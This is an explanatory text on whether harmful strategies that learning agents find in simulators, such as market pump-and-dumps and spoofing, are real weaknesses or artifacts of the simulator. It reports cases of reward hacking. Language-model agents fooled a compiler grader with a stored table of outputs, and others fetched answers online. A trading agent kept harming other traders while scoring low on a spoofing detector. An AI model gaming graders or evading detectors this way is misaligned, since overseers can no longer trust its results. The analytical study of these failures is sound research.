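# Telling real vulnerabilities from simulator artifacts when a learning agent finds a harmful strategy

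## Learned exploits, simulators and why optimizers find errors

Researchers and companies often train a computer program in a simulator, which is software that stands in for a real system such as a stock market, a road or a robot's body. The program tries many strategies and keeps the ones that score well. Occasionally it settles on a strategy that would do harm if it worked in the real system, for example by manipulating a price or forcing another vehicle to crash. A learned exploit is a harmful strategy that an optimizer finds in a simulator without anyone suggesting it. Some learned exploits expose a real weakness. Others are simulator artifacts, which depend on an error or simplification in the simulator and would not work in the real system. Both kinds can score well, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

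A small experiment on a simulated stock market shows the difficulty. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, let an algorithm search for the most profitable sequence of trades in a single stock. The algorithm was given no trading strategies and no instruction to manipulate the market. At each of 800 moments it could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. After 15 million simulated runs, the best sequence was a pump and dump, a scheme in which a trader buys to push a price up and then sells to those who followed. The algorithm bought heavily at the start. The price kept rising after its buying slowed, because the other simulated traders extrapolated the recent rise, and the algorithm then sold at the higher price.

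For the same scheme to make money on a real exchange, real traders would have to chase rising prices about as strongly as the simulated ones. Mizuta drew each simulated trader's weight on past price moves from a range reaching 100, and the weight on the stock's underlying value from a range reaching only 1. The program's purchases would also have to lift a real price by a similar amount, and the rise would have to last until the selling began and not be wiped out by it. Finally, the scheme would have to work under different chance events. All 15 million runs used the same traders and the same random numbers, so the simulated market behaved identically whenever the program traded the same way, which no real market does. Mizuta wanted only to show that an algorithm can arrive at manipulation unprompted, and one complete search is enough to show that, but it can't establish how much of the profit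 came from trend-following and how much from the particular random numbers used.

### Optimizers and simulated markets

The cases below come from two kinds of optimizer. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to increase its total reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising machine behavior, gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains points for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses points for breaking it. Evolutionary search scores a population of candidates with a fitness function, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. Mizuta's evolutionary algorithm ran for 1,500 generations of 10,000 trading sequences each. In each generation, the 400 most profitable sequences passed unchanged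 to the next, and splicing and random mutation altered the others.

Both methods need a great many trials, which is why they are run in a simulator, and both are guided only by the score. The score doesn't show which features of the simulator its builder meant to be realistic and which are shortcuts.

Mizuta's market is an agent-based model, a simulation in which the price results from the actions of many programmed traders. Each of its 900 ordinary traders forms an expectation from the stock's underlying value, the recent price trend and random noise, and then places an order. The orders meet in a limit order book, the exchange's list of waiting buy and sell orders, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. A trader can trade immediately by accepting the lowest-priced sell order or the highest-priced buy order, or can add an order to the list and wait.

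Price impact is the price change that a trader's own orders cause. For example, buying quickly uses up the cheapest sell orders, so the next buyer pays more. The impact is permanent if it stays, transient if it fades, and temporary if it affects only that trade. Manipulation by trading requires price impact, but a backtest has none because the program trades against a recording of past prices, which does not react to its orders. When Mizuta ran the search against fixed prices like these, the pump and dump did not appear, and the program instead bought a stock that was cheap relative to its underlying value.

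A manipulator can also use the order book to mislead other traders without trading much. In spoofing, a trader places orders they intend to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Mizuta's program could not have found this strategy, because all its purchases and sales were immediate and it never left an order waiting. A search can find only strategies that its permitted actions can express, so its failure to find spoofing is not evidence that the simulated market is resistant to it.

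### Four possible verdicts

An investigator with a learned exploit in hand can come to one of four conclusions.

- The exploit is real as found. The same actions, carried out in the real system, would do the same kind of harm.
- It points to a real weakness that would take another form. The strategy as written would fail, but something it relies on exists outside the simulator, and a different strategy could use it.
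- It is an artifact. The harm depends on an error or simplification, and the real system offers nothing that corresponds to it.
- The matter is undecided. The available evidence fits more than one of the other conclusions.

An exploit that fails to reproduce may still point to a real weakness, but this is easy to miss because the failure looks like a refutation. Suppose the exact sequence of 800 trades loses money on any real exchange because it fits only one stream of random numbers in the simulator. Real traders may still follow trends, and a manipulator might trigger the same reaction with fewer trades, spoofed orders or a rumor.

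If an exchange mistakes a simulator artifact for a real vulnerability, it spends money on surveillance for a pattern nobody can profit from, and honest traders whose orders resemble that pattern have to explain themselves. Dismissing a real vulnerability as an artifact leaves it open and gives the people who might have fixed it a reason not to look again. Which mistake is worse depends on the size of the harm and how much the defense costs. A cheap fix for a possible catastrophe can be worth making before anyone knows whether the vulnerability is real, but an expensive fix for a small loss usually isn't.

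### Why search favors simulator errors

A strategy's simulated score is S = V + E, where V is the value it would achieve in the real system and E is the simulator's error for that strategy, positive when the simulator overestimates V. The optimizer chooses the strategy with the largest S, which favors a large E as well as a large V. The chosen strategy's error is therefore positive on average, even if the simulator underestimates strategies as often as it overestimates them.

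The size of the effect can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose true values and errors both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and are independent of each other and from one strategy to the next. The score, which is the sum of the two, then has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The best of 10 random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 lies 3.24 above it, so the winning scores average about 2.2 and 4.6. On average, half of each winning score is error, because the true value and the error have the same distribution and neither is likely to contribute more to a high score.

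| Strategies tried | Standard deviation of true values | Standard deviation of errors | Average winning score | True value in it | Error in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |

In general, the share of error in the winning score is the variance of the errors divided by the sum of the variances of the errors and the true values. A worse simulator therefore raises the winner's score while lowering its true value, as the third row shows. In the last row no strategy has any true value, so the winning score is all error. Simulating a market with no exploitable weakness would still yield a "best exploit" with a sizeable simulated profit.

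Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an illustration by James Smith and Robert Winkler in which three options are all worth zero, but the highest estimate averages 0.85. A similar effect in auctions is the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million.

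Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their original paper, confirmed that the curse weakens as the options' true values move apart, because noise then rarely changes which option comes first. An exploit that beats every alternative by a wide margin is therefore somewhat more credible, but the investigator sees that margin only in simulated scores, and a large bug produces a wide margin too. *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues, for randomized experiments, that how to correct for the curse depends on whether the goal is to pick the best option or to estimate the value of the one picked. A defender deciding how much to spend on a fix needs the estimate.

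The half-and-half split depends on the independence assumption, which real simulators violate. Similar strategies share the same errors, so a thousand variants of one trade amount to far fewer than a thousand independent draws. Errors also tend to be larger for unusual behavior, which harmful strategies usually involve, because builders tune simulators to ordinary behavior. The error can also depend on the true value. For example, a simulated market that overreacts to every large order exaggerates precisely those manipulations that would work to some degree in reality. The numbers in the table therefore can't be used to estimate the share of error in any actual exploit, though the direction of the effect is much more robust.

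Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of it for robot control, under the name simulation optimization bias. They treat the simulator's physical parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, as uncertain and draw a set of them at random. If J(θ) is the true average performance of policy θ over all possible parameters, and Ĵ(θ) is its average performance over the parameters drawn, then

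E[max Ĵ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0,

where each maximum runs over all policies and E is the average over possible draws. The best simulated performance overstates the best true performance on average, even though Ĵ is an unbiased estimate for every single policy.

An example with two strategies and two simulators shows why. Both strategies are worth zero, but one simulator scores the first at +1 and the second at −1, and the other reverses those scores. Each strategy's average score across the simulators is correct, yet an optimizer in either simulator picks the overrated strategy and reports +1. Averaging each strategy's scores across both simulators before choosing brings the result back to zero. Muratore and colleagues do something similar by training across many randomized versions of a simulator. Adding versions does not increase the overestimate and generally reduces it, but randomizing parameters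 such as friction does not correct a fault that all the versions share.

### Exploits of physics engines

Physics engines, the programs that compute motion and collisions, have produced the best-documented artifacts. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of anecdotes from people who work with evolutionary search. One is about Karl Sims, who evolved virtual swimming creatures in the 1990s. He computed their motion with the Euler method, which advances every body part in small time steps and treats its speed as constant within each step. The errors are negligible for ordinary swimming, but they accumulate when a small limb twitches very fast, and the surplus energy they created drove some creatures through the water at impossible speeds.

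In a later simulator for soft robots, the length of the time step depended on the number of cells in the robot's body. The search produced robots with only a few cells, which made the time steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground between two checks for contact. The engine then pushed them out with an upward force, and the robots used this free energy to move. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing. In the sum above, V was disastrous, but E was large enough to outweigh it.

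Fixing one error in a simulator did not always stop the optimizer from exploiting another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at a single point in space. The physicists patched their model to forbid this, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration.

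Reinforcement learning agents also exploit simulator errors. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated yard with movable boxes and ramps. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes. The seekers later learned to climb in over ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the yard. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games the seekers were climbing onto boxes and riding them to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself even when it wasn't on the ground, so an agent standing on a box could hold it and drag it along.

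Anyone who watches a box-surfing agent can tell that something is wrong, because they know from everyday experience that energy does not come from nowhere. An artifact in a simulated market can pass for a discovery, because a simulated trader's profit breaks no law of nature and real markets do contain trend followers and prices that overreact.

### Model exploitation in recent systems

Some newer simulators are neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what happens next, rather than using hand-written physics. An agent then trains inside those predictions. Researchers call it model exploitation when the agent's policy succeeds because the learned model is wrong. In an early example retold by Dharna and colleagues, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned imitation of the video game *Doom*. The agent found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the imitation's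 monsters from ever shooting a fireball, which does not work in the real game.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) diagnoses such a failure in detail. The simulators it audited accurately predicted held-out recordings of a walking robot. Policies trained in the simplest of them fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes there, but in all 80 episodes of the physics test. The cause was that none of the 10,000 recorded rows showed a fall, so the network had no examples of falling to learn from. Even when given the true history of a robot about to fall, these simulators predicted the fall in only 0 to 12% of cases. The failed policies' states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of a policy from the Robotic World Model project, whose published simulator was under audit.

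A simulator's accuracy on recorded behavior offers limited reassurance, because it is an average over situations that occurred and an optimizer can reach others. A market simulator that matches years of ordinary trading may not reliably predict what happens when a trader deliberately pushes the price, if the record contains no such episode.

Language-model agents find flaws in a different sort of environment, made of files, programs and automatic graders. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of these agents on 147 environments and made 305 fixes to the environments during the run. One task required agents to write a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, and the grader checked the results on a set of test programs. The workspace already contained a finished compiler for other reasons. One agent ran it on the public test programs, stored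 the outputs in a table and submitted the table. This submission scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

The grader did use altered copies of the test programs to catch such tables, but it changed only names and spacing, which the agent's table ignored. Deeper rewrites that a genuine compiler would handle correctly, such as expressing constants differently, raised the table's failure rate from 0% to 98.6%.

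The same project shows that a weakness can remain after a particular exploit stops working. In another environment, agents had been copying the solutions to programming tasks from the stored history of the code. Zarov and colleagues removed the history, but a later audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the material from the internet instead. An investigator who tested only the original exploit would have found that it no longer worked, even though agents could still get the answers.

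Flaws in the reward and flaws in the simulator need different fixes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the "simulator bug", in which a policy discovers impossible behavior, separately from reward hacking, in which the reward has a loophole. Dharna and colleagues make a similar distinction but admit that it is fuzzy. Mizuta's pump and dump fits neither category well, because profit was the intended reward and the program may have earned it by means that would be possible in a real market but illegal.

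### What heavy search does and does not imply

More search increases the error in the winning score, but with bell-shaped errors it also increases the winning strategy's true value. In the table, going from 10 strategies to 1,000 raised both from 1.1 to 2.3.

That changes when a simulator is right nearly everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. Suppose a simulator's only error is a bug that adds 100 points to one strategy in a thousand, regardless of merit, and true values follow the same bell curve as before. A search over 10 strategies includes an affected strategy about 1% of the time, and the winner's true value averages 1.5. With 100 strategies, it averages 2.3. With 1,000, the search includes an affected strategy 63% of the time, and whenever it does, an affected strategy wins. The winner's average true value drops to 1.4, which is lower than with 10 strategies.

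*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the gap between a measure and the goal follows a normal distribution, pushing the measure up does only weak damage. When extreme gaps are common enough, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated, so that further optimization makes things worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) offers evidence from language models. If the score were the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, the true reward would have to keep rising with the score. In the experiments it did not, so either the noise lacked those properties or something besides noise was involved. Simulator bugs like Feldt's overflow, where the score jumps from terrible to perfect, are much more like rare, large errors than normally distributed ones.

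Stronger search also finds strategies that weaker search misses. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon game *NetHack*. It stayed on the first level, ate a hallucinogenic mold and waited until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, which the environment's check accepted. Earlier algorithms trained on the same task had not found this exploit. Failing to find exploits with weak search is therefore poor evidence that a simulator is sound. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that more capable models exploit flaws in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they do so more often.

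Late discoveries can still be real, because real weaknesses can also be rare, and those that people have not already found by ordinary means are likely to be. Lehman and colleagues report that an evolutionary search on the Atari game *Q\*bert* found a sequence of moves after which the platforms blink and the player rapidly gains points. The bug was in the game itself, and even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of it after decades of play. Early discoveries can also be false, as when Feldt's search found the overflow almost immediately.

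Strangeness is an equally bad guide to whether a strategy exploits a simulator error. A six-legged robot in the same collection solved the apparently impossible task of walking without its feet touching the ground by turning over and walking on its elbows, and Lehman and colleagues count this among the valid solutions. In the board game Go, the simulator is just the rules, so it has no error to exploit. Yet after an enormous amount of search, the program AlphaGo played a move so odd that onlookers suspected the operator had made a mistake, and the move helped it win the game.

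The amount of search still matters because it affects how far to discount the winning score. An easy way to remove part of the discount is to rerun the same strategy with fresh random numbers. The new score is no longer the largest of many, so it doesn't include the lucky draws that may have raised the original. Rerunning doesn't remove the effect of errors in the simulator's rules, since every run contains them. For a suspected simulator bug, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce the behavior, which requires someone to first work out what the agent is doing.

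## Writing down what the agent found

Training produces a list of actions or a table of numbers, and an investigator cannot check either directly against a real market. The investigator first has to restate the result as a claim that names the trader who acts, the actions, the people who react, why reacting is profitable for them, and who loses money. The claim should also list what must be true for each step to work, so that later tests can confirm or refute those assumptions one at a time.

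The table below fills in this template for the pump and dump that Mizuta's algorithm found. The simulated clock advances by one tick whenever a trader places an order.

| Part of the claim | In Mizuta's market | What this step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | One program, which can trade one share every 10 ticks | Trading is free, and the program may own or owe any number of shares |
| What it does | Buys heavily around tick 2,000 and sells between about ticks 4,000 and 6,000 | Its purchases raise the price, and the rise outlasts the buying |
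| Who reacts | 900 ordinary traders, who expect a recent rise to continue | The trend sways them more than the stock's underlying value does |
| Why the reaction pays | Their orders lift the price further and then absorb the program's sales | Enough of them keep buying while the program sells |
| Who loses | The ordinary traders as a group | They never change how they trade, however much they lose |

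Mizuta ran the same market with and without the program to find out how its orders affected the price. Both runs used the same random numbers, so any difference in price came from the program. Around tick 3,000, the price was already above the stock's underlying value, but in the ordinary traders' formula, the recent rise outweighed the overpricing.

The last row is calculated, because Mizuta gives no figures for the ordinary traders' losses. Every trade only moves cash and shares between traders. If each share left at the end is valued at the same price, all gains and losses add up to zero, so the ordinary traders together lose exactly what the program earns.

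An investigator who goes through the rules this way may also notice assumptions that a description of the strategy would leave out. Mizuta values any shares the program still holds at the end at 10,000, the stock's underlying value, whatever the market price is. This prevents the program from making a paper profit by pushing up the final price. But if the program has sold more shares than it owned, which the model allows, the rule also lets it in effect buy them back at 10,000 without moving the price. A real manipulator would have to buy them in the market. The pump and dump may not depend on this rule, but the published result doesn't show whether it does.

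### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The sentence "an AI can learn to manipulate markets" could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that a profitable manipulation exists in some model, that a learning algorithm can find it there, or that it would make money in a real market.

One profitable strategy is enough to show that a manipulation exists in a model, whether a person or a program wrote it. To show that a learner can find the manipulation, researchers have to specify the learning algorithm, how much it trains and what it can observe, and then count how often it succeeds. A claim about a real market needs evidence from outside the model.

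A successful search proves that the strategy exists in the model, but a strategy can exist there without any learner finding it. For instance, *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) reports that none of its methods could identify manipulation opportunities when volatility was large. Whether a learner can find a manipulation matters most for firms that might manipulate by accident. Deliberate manipulators can program the strategy by hand, so they only need to know whether it works.

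### What a single search can show

Mizuta offered the single search as proof that an algorithm can discover manipulation, which was enough to argue for regulation. Mizuta leaves the question of how easily one does so to future work on faster computers.

A single success puts only a weak lower limit on p, the probability that a complete search, started afresh with a new set of simulated traders, finds a pump and dump. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success rules out only values of p below 5%, while twenty successes in twenty attempts would rule out values below 86%. The 15 million simulated runs all belong to one search, so they count as only one attempt.

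The winning strategy is also a fixed list of 800 actions that doesn't respond to the price. Mizuta acknowledges that the method produces nothing to test on new data, and argues that a proof of possibility doesn't require such a test. If the list lost money when replayed with different random numbers, that might only be because its timing no longer suited the market.

However many times a program searches in backtesting, it won't find manipulation, because its orders can't move recorded prices. Mizuta infers that nobody needs to worry about unintended manipulation by programs that learn this way. This is right for manipulation that a program learns because it was profitable in training. But a program trained on recorded prices can still move real ones when it starts trading, and its builder will have had no chance to see the consequences in training.

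### How much the designer built in

The experiments differ greatly in how much of the manipulation the researchers built in. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, built in nearly all of it. They reduced trading to moves on a grid two squares high and three wide. Each square represents a combination of holdings in two contracts, and the trader tries to reach the corner with the most of both. An obstacle on one square represents a lack of willing sellers. The trader can buy or sell either contract, honestly or by spoofing, or wait. Spoofing moves the obstacle out of the way, which represents the effect of a misleading order on other traders.

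The program had the rules of this grid and used them to compute the best action for each square, so it didn't need trial and error. From the top-left corner, a spoofer reaches the goal in two moves and an honest trader in four. When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the cost of a spoofing action from 1 to 4.53, to represent a fine, only honest actions remained optimal.

A hand calculation reproduces that figure. Suppose the goal pays 1 at every step after the trader arrives, and each step into the future reduces a payment's value by 5%. The payments are then worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 on arrival. The honest route takes four moves that cost 1 each, and working backward through them gives it a value of 12.58. A spoof followed by one honest move is worth 17.1 minus the cost of the spoof, so spoofing is worse than the honest route when it costs more than 4.52. This threshold follows from the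 grid layout and the chosen payments, and it can't be used to estimate what fine would deter a real spoofer.

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also made spoofing unreliable, but it remained among the best actions in some squares even when it moved the obstacle only 10% of the time. They treated pinging similarly. A fast trader pings by placing orders and canceling them almost at once to detect large orders that the order book does not display. Their trader couldn't be sure whether such orders existed, and pinging stopped being optimal when its cost rose to 4.91.

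Over 92-day periods of recorded S&P 500 and Nasdaq index prices, average returns were 7.68% for spoofing, 6.85% for honest active trading, and 5.83% for buying and holding. A spoof order can't change recorded prices, so the spoofer's advantage must come from gains that the calculation assigned to spoofing.

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues say that they chose a grid on which manipulation could be optimal, and that manipulation may not emerge on a more complex one. They also write that their model predicts spoofers' activity, and they recommend fines. Results from this grid support only the claim that spoofing can be the best strategy in a model designed to allow it.

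Gu, Wang and colleagues, in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, used a much richer simulated market but still built in the spoof. Each time their spoofer arrives, it places a misleading buy order for 200 shares and a genuine sell order for one share. Reinforcement learning chooses only the price of the sell order, so the experiment can't show whether a learner would come up with spoofing. They designed it to compare market conditions, and found that spoofing earned far less when a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell, kept closely spaced orders near the stock's underlying value.

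In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas gave their learner no spoofing action. The learner is a market maker that can place a small or large waiting order on either side of the book, trade immediately, or do nothing. Any unfilled waiting order disappears before the next step. The market maker's reward is its trading profit minus αq², where q is the number of shares it owns or owes and α measures how much it dislikes holding them.

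In this model, a large buy order makes demand look strong, so a sell order placed at the next step is more likely to fill. Each order is ordinary on its own, but Cartea and colleagues count the pair as spoofing. A market maker with shares to sell may do better with this pair than by just offering the shares. But the large buy order could fill and leave it with even more shares, so spoofing is optimal only when α is low enough. The market maker combines the two orders itself, but the combination works because of an assumption the modelers made. They assumed that a large order always tilts the book at the next step, after the order is gone, because other traders react late and add orders on the same side.

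A second market maker can increase spoofing. In one test with Amazon's stock, Cartea and colleagues trained two market makers separately, then let them trade together, each starting with no shares. One completed an average of 32.8 spoofing sequences in 50 steps, compared with 14.5 when it traded alone, because each could exploit the tilts that the other created. When both started with the same surplus of shares, spoofing became less frequent overall.

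Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, trained an agent in a larger market with 1,000 ordinary traders, who trade on private estimates of the stock's value, and 10 high-frequency traders, who predict short-term price moves from the balance of orders in the book. The agent can buy at once, offer to buy slightly below the current price, refresh or cancel that offer, sell its shares, or do nothing. Its reward is its profit minus a small fee for each request to the exchange. The agent learns through Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation and updates those estimates with experience.

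The reward doesn't mention spoofing, but Byrd had already checked that it could be profitable. A hand-written spoofing program made money in the same market, and Byrd then wrote one spoofing policy and one honest policy from the agent's list of actions to confirm that both could profit. The agent also had a speed advantage. Its messages took 33 nanoseconds to reach the exchange, while the fastest high-frequency trader's took 21 microseconds, more than 600 times as long.

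Each agent trained for 10 simulated days and traded for another 10, and Byrd repeated this 10 times. An agent that could only buy immediately, sell immediately or wait earned an average of $405 a day. An agent with the full list of actions averaged between $23,644 and $120,997 a day, depending on the size of its orders. Byrd had trained a neural network to recognize the hand-written spoofer from sequences of 20 actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, this detector gave the unrestricted agent an average score of 0.755 and the honest policy 0. The repeated runs make this better evidence than Mizuta's single search that a learner can find the strategy. But the gap in profit doesn't isolate the effect of spoofing, because the restricted agent couldn't place waiting orders for any purpose, honest or not.

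Byrd then reduced the agent's reward for a profitable sale whenever the detector's score was high. The agent still earned $19,987 a day, with an average score of 0.072, and Byrd concludes that it had learned not to spoof. However, the high-frequency traders, excluding the fastest, still lost an average of $86,130 each per day, compared with $1,776 when they faced the restricted agent, so something in the agent's trading was costing them money. Byrd acknowledges that the study equates spoofing with a high detector score, so the result depends on how well the detector works.

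An agent with a different list of actions found a different manipulation. In a later experiment, *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) gave a trading agent control of a language model that posts to a feed read by other simulated traders. The agent learned to increase its profit by manipulating the sentiment of the posts.

### Who gains and who loses

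A manipulator's profit can be a poor guide to the harm done. At its most profitable order size, the agent in Byrd's spoofing experiment made about $121,000 a day. The ten high-frequency traders together lost about $5 million, based on their average loss multiplied by the number of traders. The agent received about 2% of this, and nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 ordinary traders, who took no part in the deception.

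The high-frequency traders kept following the same rule even though most of them lost more than half a million dollars each per simulated day. This assumption is worth checking, because a real firm with such losses would change its program or stop trading. The agent's profit on the first day might therefore be realistic even if its average over many days is not.

Sometimes the losers are not in the simulation. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) studies benchmarks, which are published figures, such as interest rates or average prices, that contracts use to set payments. The benchmark in its simulated market is the volume-weighted average price of all trades. One manipulator trades alongside ten background traders. It can hold at most 10 shares, but it also has an outside contract under which it receives or pays 40 times the benchmark,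 depending on which side of the contract it holds.

The manipulator follows the same simple trading rule as the other traders, except that it can raise or lower its order prices by a fixed amount. Shearer and colleagues let it choose a shift of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 in a market where a share is worth about 100,000. They ran at least 50,000 simulations for each combination of strategies they examined and looked for equilibria, in which no trader can do better by being the only one to switch strategy. Every market setting they tried had an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose a shift of 2,500.

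The agent lost money on its trades because it bought at high prices or sold at low ones, but it made more on its contract than it lost. The background traders also gained, because they were on the other side of those trades. The manipulation therefore made every trader in the simulation better off. Shearer and colleagues point out that the losers were the people on the other side of the benchmark contracts, whom the simulation leaves out, and that the background traders have no incentive to help stop the manipulation.

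Shearer and colleagues wrote the manipulative strategies by hand, so their experiment shows only that profitable manipulation exists in the model. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) added strategies generated by deep reinforcement learning and reported the same pattern of gains and losses. In both studies, the motive to manipulate came from the outside contract.

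Real traders have such motives. Shearer and colleagues cite the convictions for manipulating LIBOR, an interest rate to which more than $300 trillion of loans were tied. But LIBOR was based on figures that banks reported themselves, so those cases are not evidence that a trader can profitably move a benchmark based on actual trades.

### From the model to Nasdaq

Of these experiments, the one by Cartea and colleagues makes the most direct use of real market data. They took order-book records for six Nasdaq stocks from April 2023 and measured how far the book leaned to one side with the formula

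ω = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a),

where V_b is the number of shares in buy orders at the best price and V_a the number in sell orders. They call the book buy-heavy when ω is above 1/3 and sell-heavy when it is below −1/3. They then added imaginary one-share orders to the back of the queue and worked out from the records whether each would have filled.

For Cisco, a sell order had a 6.7% chance of filling within five seconds when the book was sell-heavy and a 17.7% chance when it was buy-heavy. The difference was smaller for Microsoft, at 55.8% and 62.9%. Cartea and colleagues proved that spoofing is the optimal strategy for some values of α if two conditions hold. Sell orders must fill more readily than buy orders in a buy-heavy book, and buy orders more readily than sell orders in a sell-heavy one. The chance of a fill must also rise or fall steadily as the book shifts from sell-heavy to buy-heavy.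 All six stocks met both conditions at intervals of 5, 1 and 0.5 seconds.

They conclude that conditions on Nasdaq are conducive to algorithms learning to spoof. García Arenas (2025) develops the same model in a thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, and makes the stronger claim that algorithms "will learn to manipulate Nasdaq's limit order book". No algorithm in either study traded on Nasdaq, and three steps in the argument remain unresolved.

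The records show that orders fill at different rates when the book is tilted, but they don't show that a trader can produce the same effect by tilting it deliberately. A natural tilt may reflect real demand, which persists, whereas a large order that soon disappears may draw little response. For Cartea and colleagues' conditions to hold, a large order must succeed in tilting the book at a minimum rate that varies by stock. That rate is between 50% and 80% for most of the stocks, and between 80% and 96% for Cisco and Intel. The study does not measure how often a large order succeeds in practice.

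The proof also identifies the best strategy and assumes that the learning algorithm finds it. In theory, standard methods such as Q-learning reach the best strategy given enough experience and a market with fixed rules, but neither is guaranteed in a real market. Finally, the theorem proves that spoofing is optimal for some values of α but doesn't identify them, so it can't show that actual market makers fall in that range.

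An investigator should be careful about using the word "spoofing" when writing down the claim. US commodities law defines it by the intent to cancel an order before it executes. In an example using Amazon's stock, Cartea and colleagues found that their market maker used the strategy only when it preferred to have the large order filled, because it could then sell the shares quickly at a profit. García Arenas therefore calls the general behavior quote-based manipulation and keeps "spoofing" for cases in which the trader prefers the misleading order not to fill. Because the same pair of orders can be spoofing or not depending on the trader's intent, the template's entry for what the agent does should list its orders and leave the legal label for later.

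## Removing parts of the model to see what the strategy depends on

Once the claim lists what each step assumes, an investigator can test many of those assumptions inside the simulator, without outside data. The easiest check is to rerun the exploit with new random numbers. The next checks, in order of increasing effort, are to shorten the simulator's time step, audit everyone's cash and holdings, and replace the learned policy with the simplest rule that still works. The check that takes the most work is the removal test, in which the investigator switches off one assumption at a time to see whether the exploit still works.

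### Random numbers and time steps

A program generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Training seeds affect which strategies the search tries, while evaluation seeds affect what happens when a finished strategy runs. Running one trained policy on 20 evaluation seeds shows whether it still works under different chance events. Measuring how often training produces such a policy requires repeating the training with new seeds, as it would for Mizuta's single search.

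A few training runs can agree by luck. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on each of eight simulated tasks. On two of the tasks, the first three runs gave nearly the same result and the next 17 contradicted it. Comparisons can need many more runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) calculates that it takes 93 seeds to detect a 10-percentage-point difference in how often two kinds of neural network learn a task, and 369 to detect a 5-point difference. An investigator can therefore confirm with a few runs that an exploit recurs, but needs many more to tell whether a change to the simulator made it slightly rarer.

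The time step matters because a strategy may work only when nothing can happen between steps. A shorter step would have helped to show that the swimming creatures and soft robots that Lehman and colleagues describe were exploiting simulator errors. Once the programmers fixed the errors, the swimmers evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

In a market, a shorter step can also change how strongly orders move the price. Farmer and Joshi, in *The price dynamics of common trading strategies*, considered rules in which each order multiplies the price by a factor that depends only on the order's size. They showed that splitting an order leaves the final price unchanged only if the change in the logarithm of the price is proportional to the order's size. Under a square-root rule, if an order for 100 shares moves the price by √100 = 10 units, four orders for 25 shares move it by 5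 units each, or 20 in total. Cutting each day into four steps therefore doubles the impact of an order spread evenly over the day, unless the investigator halves the impact coefficient.

Simulators often restrict prices to a grid, and the investigator can make that grid finer too. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) studied pairs of pricing programs that learn to charge more than the competitive price in a simulated market. It measured their prices with an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the price a monopolist would choose. The index averaged 0.64 when the programs could choose among 15 prices and 0.23 when they could choose among 200. However, the programs had the same amount of training in both cases, so they tried each combination of prices less often on the finer grid, and the lower index may partly reflect too little training.

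### Who pays for the profit

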